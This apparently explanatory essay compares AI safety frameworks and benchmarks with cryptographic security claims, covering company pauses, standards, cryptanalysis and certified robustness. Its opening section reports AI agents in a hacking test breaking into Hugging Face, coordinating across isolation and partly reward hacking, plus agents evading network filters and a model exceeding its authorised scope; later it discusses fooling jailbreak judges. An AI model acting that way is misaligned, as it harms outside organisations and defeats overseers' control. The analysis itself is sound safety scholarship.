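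Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, so the attack was partly a case of reward hacking.

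The Preparedness Framework did not stop the attack, and the victim disclosed it before OpenAI traced it. The harm also came from a test of dangerous capabilities, which capability thresholds depend on. Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

The table lists the main pauses and delays. The last column shows whether a capability threshold called for each one.

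| Announced or reported | What happened | Circumstances | Did a threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls | It could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes, if OpenAI treated Astra as Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the concern about Astra | Possibly in part |
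| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Its models had breached three organisations | None that it named |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded network restrictions | No, an incident prompted it |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Probably not |
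| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | It wanted to meet a higher safety standard | Probably not |

OpenAI's pause on 7 August is the best evidence that a threshold changed what a company did. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked them. But the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier and may have influenced both the assessment and the response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that OpenAI found its existing rules inadequate.

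The September pause followed more directly from an incident. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations point to a failure that had already occurred, and neither mentions a threshold.

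GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The framework METR reviewed tracked biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities, none of which measures whether a model respects limits. OpenAI may have added a rule about this after August. If it did not, shelving the model was a sound decision that its published thresholds did not require. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

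Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest exception to the idea that only incidents cause pauses. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was insufficient, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his announcement as the second part of his September call for a slowdown.

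Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to inadequate safeguards against misuse. The postponement fits Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections against misuse, so the policy may have contributed to it.

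The training delay is harder to attribute to the policy. Anthropic promised to delay if it had a significant lead or if its competitors were all demonstrably careful. Amodei said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a significant lead doubtful. Events at OpenAI make the other condition doubtful too. The delay seems to have been a voluntary step beyond the policy. It also weakens the argument that a developer can't slow down unless its competitors do too, though six weeks is much shorter than the pause the earlier pledge might have required. Amodei now wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

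A smaller commitment did work exactly as written. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards. The goal named a task, a comparison and a date, so a failure would have been visible. But the company judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require it to give up a product launch.

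### Standards that certify a process

ISO/IEC 42001 has avoided most of these problems because it covers how a company manages AI risks rather than how its models behave. An auditor certifies that the company has a management system, which includes justifying any control it leaves out and correcting what goes wrong. The certificate doesn't show how often a model gives dangerous answers or whether it can escape a test environment.

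Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Its models' attacks on three organisations did not by themselves contradict the certificate, because the standard does not guarantee that there will be no incidents. If the company recorded the failures, found their causes and changed its tests, that response would count as evidence that the system worked. To show that the certificate was wrong, an outsider would need evidence that Anthropic had not followed the required process, and the company holds most of that evidence.

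The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is even harder to break. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, offers no certificate, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A company can follow it carefully and still release a system that others would consider unsafe.

Such standards help assign responsibility and keep records, which matter a great deal after an incident. However, their durability does not mean that they protect people better than a capability threshold does. A threshold can fail because it depends on what the model can do. A buyer who takes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a model is safe is mistaken, because the standard certifies how an organization manages AI, not the safety of its models.

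Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe the opposite confusion, in which people treat an evaluation as a standard. Following NIST, they define a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by subject experts and usually approved by a recognised body. Its authority comes partly from how it is developed and approved. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting rules, requires a balance of interests and has a process for dealing with objections.

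AI evaluations usually go through no comparable process. A company or research group releases a benchmark, often without consulting the people its results will affect. In other industries, evaluations check whether a product meets an agreed standard, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and then takes the standard's place. Calling the evaluation a standard makes it look neutral, expert and universal without justification. There are also many competing benchmarks and little agreement on which to use, so companies can choose the ones that suit them.

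This changes who has authority. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation can appear to be an expert on the subject, and the political question of which harms matter most starts to look technical. Abdu and Jacobs also quote testimony in which Amodei compared AI with aircraft and cars, noted that AI testing was much less mature, and asked for funding for measurement. They read the testimony as a case for delaying regulation until the tests improve.

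That reading fits Amodei's later position less well, since he now asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. The essay also relies mainly on statements by companies and officials, which show that they use the language of standards but not how much that language has changed policy. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that formal standards have their own problems with industry influence, and they don't think making evaluations more like standards would be enough.

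They recommend that policymakers agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and give domain experts and affected people a say in both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks partly follow this order, because they describe a dangerous ability in words before looking for evidence of it. But each company writes its own threshold, chooses the evidence, judges the result and can revise the text.

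## What does a cryptographic standard claim, and how does it fail?

Cryptographic standards leave much less to their authors' judgement. Cryptographers state a security claim as a game with fixed rules. Anyone can play without the designers' permission, and a player who wins more often than the claim allows has refuted it.

### The game behind a claim

In the usual game for encryption, the attacker writes two messages of the same length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them with a secret key and hands back the result. The attacker may ask the referee to encrypt other messages too, up to an agreed number, and then guesses which of the two the referee picked. A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage over guessing:

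advantage = 2 × (chance of winning) − 1

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The claim holds if no attacker using at most t steps of computation and q requests has an advantage above ε, where t, q and ε are stated numbers.

The game's rules favour the attacker by letting them choose what the victim encrypts, which real attackers can rarely do. A scheme that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones. But the game does not cover anything outside its rules, such as a thief stealing the key or a programmer generating keys badly.

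Digital signatures, which show who issued a document and that nobody has altered it, need a different game. The attacker collects signatures on messages it chooses and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. NIST asks for security against this attacker in its competition for new signature schemes.

Because the rules are exact, a refutation can be exact too. The designers of HAWK, a candidate in that competition, claimed several properties beyond resistance to forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim for the scheme as specified. Several of the relevant games let the attacker register a public key it made itself, and HAWK's reference software barely checks such keys. The paper did not show that anyone could forge another person's HAWK signature, which is tested by a separate game.

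### Bits of security

A scheme has k bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^k steps. More precisely, an attacker who runs for t steps should have an advantage of at most about t/2^k. Trying keys one by one reaches this limit, since testing t of the 2^k possible keys gives a t/2^k chance of finding the right one.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A billion machines that each test a billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, but under ten years to try every 88-bit key.

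### What a security proof proves

For most schemes, cryptographers can't prove directly that every attack fails, so they prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem they assume to be hard. This kind of proof, called a security reduction, shows how to turn any successful attack into a method for solving that problem.

The recipe may lose something along the way. Suppose that nobody with t steps can solve the problem with a probability above t/2^128. Suppose also that the recipe turns an attacker with advantage ε into a solver that takes about as long but succeeds with a probability of only ε/2^40. Then

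ε/2^40 ≤ t/2^128, and therefore ε ≤ t/2^88.

The assumption provides 128 bits, but the proof guarantees only 88.

This kind of loss can come from a guess inside the proof. To use a forger, the solver may have to hide the hard problem in one of the forger's requests without knowing which request the forgery will depend on. If the forger makes 2^40 requests, the solver has a 1 in 2^40 chance of picking the right one.

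The proof guarantees only 88 bits of security. The scheme may still have 128 bits, and there may be no known attack that takes 2^88 steps. Designers who want a proven 128 bits can use a problem with 168 bits of hardness, which makes the scheme slower, or look for a proof that loses fewer bits. Many accept the gap and choose key sizes based on the best known attack.

| Part of the claim | How outsiders can check it | What can still go wrong |
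|---|---|---|
| Definition of the game | Compare its rules with how people will use the scheme | Real attackers can do something the rules leave out |
| Security reduction | Follow each step of the proof | An error goes unnoticed for years |
| Hardness assumption | They can only try to refute it | Somebody finds a faster method |
| A claimed break | Run the attack and see whether it wins the game | The attack costs too much to run |

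The hardness assumption is the unproven part. Proving it for any of the public-key problems in use would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics. The evidence for it is years of failed attacks, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many capable people have tried. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that too few have, even for the old problem behind RSA encryption, and especially for newer problems involving codes and lattices.

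### SHA-1 and the two files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that software uses to identify the file. A digital signature, for instance, normally covers a document's hash rather than the whole document. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash.

SHA-1 produces a 160-bit hash. Someone who hashes 2^80 files has about 2^159 pairs of files, and each pair has a 1 in 2^160 chance of having the same hash. The chance of at least one collision is about 39%, so cryptographers expected finding one to take around 2^80 steps.

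| Year | Event | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST publishes SHA-1 as a standard | 2^80 expected |
| 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu describe a faster attack on paper | 2^69 |
| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures | |
| 2015 | Researchers find a collision in SHA-1's inner component | 2^57.5 |
| 2017 | Researchers publish two files with the same hash | About 2^63 |
| 2030 | Last year in which NIST allows SHA-1 for new protection | |

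*Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) reported a collision that took ten days to compute on 64 graphics processors. The attackers could choose the function's starting value, which SHA-1 fixes, so the result was a warning rather than a full break. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported a collision with the fixed starting value. Stevens and colleagues say on the project's website that this took the equivalent of 110 graphics processors running for a year, compared with 12 million for a search without shortcuts.

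"The First Collision for Full SHA-1" presented two PDF files that differ in content but have the same SHA-1 hash. Anyone can check this in under a second by hashing both files, without understanding the attack or trusting the people who found it.

The files disproved the claim that nobody could find a collision. An attacker who writes two documents with the same hash can get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other. The files did not show how to make a new file match the hash of somebody else's existing one, which is much harder, so documents that honest people had already signed were in much less danger.

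SHA-1 stayed in use long after a theoretical attack in 2005 showed it was weak. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues still found it in website certificates and in Git, and said many companies had put off replacing it because a real collision seemed impractical. NIST set 31 December 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack, as the final date for applying cryptographic protection with SHA-1. It will then move certified products that list SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. Software may still need SHA-1 to handle older data.

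### Competitions, and two candidates that fell

NIST chose AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, through a public competition that ended in 2000. It did the same for SHA-3 after attacks had weakened SHA-1, and in 2016 it called for schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Teams submit a full specification, working code and exact security claims. Other cryptographers, including rival teams, then try to break the submissions over several years while NIST narrows the field.

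SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, reached the fourth round of the post-quantum competition in July 2022. Its secret was a map between two elliptic curves. Finding such a map from the curves alone is thought to be hard, but SIKE's public keys also revealed what the map did to certain points. Later that month, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) used those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover keys at the lowest security level in about an hour on one processor core.

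Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) describes an attack that recovers the secret key for one of its proposed key sizes in 53 hours on average. That key size was supposed to meet a NIST security level defined as at least as hard to break as searching for a 128-bit AES key.

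Neither attack ruled out other schemes based on the same branch of mathematics. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still includes SQIsign, which also uses maps between elliptic curves but does not reveal the points that one of the attacks relied on. It also includes UOV, the simpler scheme that Rainbow extended, and Beullens is on UOV's team.

Both attacks came early enough that nobody had to withdraw a standard. Rainbow had been public for 17 years and SIKE's underlying design for 11, so a few years without a break prove little about a scheme's security.

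### Failures that a hard problem does not prevent

A standard can fail even if its underlying problem is as hard as assumed. OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering, came with a security proof in 2004 and became part of an ISO standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering, 2019) showed that the proof was wrong. One of OCB2's components is secure only under certain conditions, and OCB2 sometimes violates them.

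The simplest forgery takes one request, for the encryption of a two-block message with a specially chosen first block. The attacker combines parts of the result to get a new one-block ciphertext and the code that marks it as genuine. The receiver always accepts it, whichever cipher OCB2 uses. Further attacks revealed message contents. ISO removed OCB2 from its standard about 15 years after the proof appeared. The related methods OCB1 and OCB3 were not affected.

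The problem with Dual_EC_DRBG was who had chosen its constants. NIST standardised it in 2006 as a generator of random-looking bits for secret keys. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. There is always a number d such that P = dQ, and as far as anyone knows, calculating d from the points is infeasible. But someone who picks d first can construct P and Q to match it.

At a conference in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained how the owner of d could use a small amount of the generator's output to predict everything it produces afterward. Each output reveals all but 16 bits of one coordinate of a multiple of Q. The owner tries the 2^16 possible completions and multiplies each resulting point by d, which gives a candidate for the generator's next internal state. A few more output bits identify the right candidate.

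The points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), without a verifiable account of their origin. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks said that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST advised against the generator that September and later removed it from the standard. Anyone can demonstrate the trapdoor with their own pair of points, but no public test can show whether the NSA kept d. Users therefore could not rule out the suspicion, which was enough to end the generator's place in the standard.

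FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, and accredited laboratories test products against it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes ROCA, a fault in a widely used library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library ran in devices certified under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, an international scheme.

RSA keys need two large random primes. To save time, the library built each prime p as

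p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a are random. For 512-bit keys, this left 99 random bits in a 256-bit prime. The researchers could factor an affected 2,048-bit key with less than 100 years of work by a single processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

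RSA itself remained unbroken. The affected keys worked normally, so testing whether the products signed and encrypted correctly would not have exposed the fault. But once the researchers knew the pattern, anyone could detect an affected key from its public part in a fraction of a second.

### Security margins and the AI attacks of July 2026

Cryptographers expect attacks to improve, so they make schemes stronger than the best known attack requires. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Researchers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds, and the gap between the most rounds they can break and the full ten gives a rough idea of the margin. The best attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, needs about 2^126 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. That makes it a break by the strict definition, but it is of no practical use.

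In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a faster attack on seven rounds, found almost entirely by its model Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier attack had to try 256 possible values at one stage. The model found a quantity that is the same for all of them, which made the attack as a whole 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages per second, would take more than a million years to do this.

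A claimed break is easy to check only if it takes little enough computation to run. Nobody can run this attack, and although the model found it in about a week, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green doubts that the full theoretical speed-up would be achieved in practice.

Anthropic's other main result, on HAWK, was much more damaging. HAWK is a signature scheme built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to van Gent and Pulles (2025), researchers had already found a symmetry that broke HAWK's original hardness assumption, so its designers changed the definition to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles also proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could recover keys much faster, but it remained unknown whether anyone could find one efficiently.

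Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, presented the symmetry that Claude had found. Their proof attacks HAWK by reducing key recovery to finding shortest vectors in lattices of about half the original dimension, a much easier task. They estimate that breaking HAWK-512 takes 2^108 operations instead of 2^150, and breaking HAWK-1024 takes 2^182 instead of 2^288.

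This roughly halves the dimension, although Anthropic describes it as halving the key strength. HAWK-512 lost 28% of its bits of security, which still put it far below its target level of about 2^143 operations. The researchers also recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in a few hours on one server. Others can run the code to check whether it finds the key.

The designers received the attack in June and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the attack was published and eleven weeks after HAWK reached the third round. They explain on their website, *Hawk*, that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive. A HAWK-512 public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes, close to the 1,563 bytes for its rival FN-DSA-512. HAWK-1024 needs 3,661 bytes.

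The attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher who guided the model was not a lattice expert. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so other candidates may also have weaknesses that people could find by applying known methods more thoroughly. Green thinks the timing is fortunate, because the world is only now moving to new public-key schemes.

### The post-quantum standards in late 2026

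A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. NIST therefore set withdrawal dates without waiting for a practical break. Under its final plan of October 2026, NIST deprecates the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). Data owners may keep using a deprecated method at their own risk, but they may not use a disallowed one for the stated purpose.

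The most sensitive US federal systems must move sooner, with quantum-resistant methods in place for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. These deadlines leave little time, since NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years.

The replacements are at different stages:

- *ML-KEM*, for agreeing on keys, has been a standard since August 2024. It uses lattices.
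- *ML-DSA*, for signatures, became a standard at the same time and also uses lattices.
- *SLH-DSA*, also from August 2024, relies on hash functions. Its signatures are much larger, at 7,856 bytes or more in the versions standardised then.
- *HQC*, which uses error-correcting codes, is the backup that NIST chose for ML-KEM in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.
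- *FN-DSA*, another lattice signature scheme, was still waiting for its draft standard in mid-2026, when Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* expected one imminently.
- *Eight further signature schemes* remain in the additional competition after HAWK's withdrawal, out of 40 candidates in 2023.

Much of this depends on lattices, mostly structured ones, whose repeating patterns keep keys short. An attacker might be able to exploit those patterns. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, quotes an argument from the official analysis of ML-KEM, then named Kyber, that the best known attacks made no use of this structure. That is weak evidence about attacks nobody has found yet.

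Bernstein (2025) had already argued that known attacks had improved by more than ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, and that NIST should stop claiming ML-KEM was as hard to break as AES. The attacks require far too much computation to demonstrate, so both sides must rely on estimates.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased version of Claude. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, so it overtakes them once keys are large enough, but it is much slower for keys of the size people use. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers in advance estimated that attacking even the weakest version of the standards with it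 would take far more than 2^1000 operations.

The result still weakens the case for structured lattices. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the panel's assessment that if designers scaled up the standards, protection against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether any improvement could threaten the real standards. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support. The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key schemes available.

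As of 1 December, no independent mathematicians had checked the proofs. Anthropic had also written them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Only AI models had checked that the two matched.

The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum schemes and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. About 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, already uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older method. The panel also asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, including less efficient ones.

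*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that two days after the papers appeared, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders can test the claims in Anthropic's published papers, but if the government's warning also refers to unpublished attacks, they have to take the government's word for those.

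## Which AI claims can be checked as cryptographic claims are?

Few claims about AI systems are as easy for outsiders to refute as the best cryptographic claims, although some come close. The table compares a typical cryptographic standard with a typical AI benchmark or safety standard.

| | Cryptographic standard | AI benchmark or safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the claim | No attacker with t steps wins a defined game with an advantage above ε | An ability or a danger described in words, plus a score |
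| Attacker assumed | Anyone within the stated limits, using any method | Usually a fixed set of prompts or a hired team |
| Proof of a break | A collision, a forgery or a recovered key | Usually an audit, whose reviewers may disagree |
| Margin | Extra bits or rounds beyond the best known attack | Distance between a score and a threshold, which a better harness can erase |
| Effect of publication | More people look for flaws, and keys stay secret | More people look for flaws, but answers can enter training data |
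| Withdrawal | A standards body sets a date, often years ahead | Developers stop reporting the score or rewrite the commitment |

### Secret keys and secret questions

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a scheme except the key, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designers can therefore publish a sound scheme without weakening it, which lets many more people look for flaws. If a key leaks, its owner can generate another in moments, and the scheme is as strong as before.

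A private benchmark hides its questions, which are the measuring instrument itself. If they leak, somebody has to write new ones, which can take experts months. The new questions may be easier or harder, so the old and new scores are hard to compare. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. The owner of a benchmark has to weigh the risk of contamination against the risk of unnoticed errors, a choice that designers of ciphers don't face.

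### How a dispute ends

Two files with the same SHA-1 hash proved that someone could find a collision. Audits of SWE-Bench Pro were less conclusive. Their estimates of the share of faulty tasks ranged from 27% to 66%, partly because reviewers differed on what counted as a fault.

Some breaks of AI benchmarks are nearly as easy to check as a hash collision. Anyone can run one of BenchJack's cheating programs through a benchmark's official procedure and look at the score.

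Jailbreaks are much harder to judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, compare them with attacks on image classifiers, which succeed if a small change to a picture leads to a wrong label. Researchers can measure the size of the change and check the label. With a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judges. And if a defence filters answers in much the same way as the judge does, it can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

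*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites findings that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Newer models may do better, but people without the relevant expertise also struggle and often can't tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) divides a safety evaluation into three stages and finds common problems at each, so replacing the judge would not fix the evaluation by itself.

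A jailbreak can also stop working before anyone has confirmed it, because developers update many models without announcing the change, whereas the SHA-1 collision from 2017 will always work.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all inputs. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

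p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That may be good enough for some uses, but a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

Bounding the failure rate at 2^-128 in the same way would take about 10^39 trials, far more than anyone could run. Cryptographers get such numbers from their knowledge of a scheme's structure rather than from testing, which lets them reason about attacks that would take too much computation to run. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large language model behaves.

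The 0.1% bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. The confidence in that bound is about 63%, and at 95% confidence the bound is three failures per million miles. Even that bound may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

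Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs the test missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness is the closest AI counterpart to a cryptographic guarantee. An image classifier may give a different answer after a change to the picture that no person would notice. A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

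Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such certificates for large neural networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label every copy. The most common label becomes the answer.
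3. Calculate from the counts a lower bound, pA, on the probability of the winning label, and an upper bound, pB, on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

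The radius limits the size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Each pixel value ranges from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could take one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps each. If an attacker spread a change of size 1.16 evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value would shift by less than one step.

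The method works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot swing far. Cohen and colleagues worked out how far it could swing with the worst possible classifier. When there are only two labels, a change of size d can lower the winner's probability from pA to

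Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this reaches one half when d is 1.16, the point at which the vote could flip. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

Like a cryptographic claim, the certificate sets a limit on what the attacker may do and covers every method within that limit. It also has a stated chance of being wrong, because pA and pB are estimated from random samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets this chance at 0.1% and uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

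The number of copies limits the radius, for the same reason that 3,000 trials can't prove a failure rate of zero. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, pA can be no higher than about 99.93%, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.6. A million copies would raise that limit only to about 2.2.

### How good the certificates are now

Sun and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet. Each figure is the share of pictures that the system labelled correctly and could certify up to the given size of change.

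| Noise | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each picture, with further training | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Progress since then has been slow, and at 1.0 the best system in the table still can't certify a correct answer for almost half of the pictures. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Choosing the noise separately for each picture reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Earlier methods also chose the noise this way, but Sun and colleagues' version allows a flexible choice without keeping a record of previously tested pictures.

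Certificates also take a long time to compute. On the small pictures in another dataset, CIFAR-10, the standard method took 14 seconds per picture on one graphics card, and the new one took 23. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of noisy runs with a single run of another model that estimates the radius, and reports nearly the same certified accuracy. This helps most when someone needs to certify many pictures for the same classifier.

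A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that ignores the picture and always favours the same label with a probability of 0.75. This useless classifier would get a certificate for every picture, with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. The usual certificate doesn't cover changes such as rotating the picture, which alters many pixel values at once.

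Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model. A certificate that its owner has to hide is much less useful to outsiders than a cryptographic claim that anyone can test.

### From pixels to harmful answers

The method is hard to apply to language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that text consists of separate symbols, so there is no direct equivalent of adding a little Gaussian noise to a word.

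SmoothLLM, an early certified defence against jailbreaks, instead changes characters in the prompt at random and combines the model's answers to the altered versions. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In its experiments, the success rate of attacks fell as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore offers a probabilistic guarantee based on how known attacks behave, but a new kind of jailbreak may behave differently.

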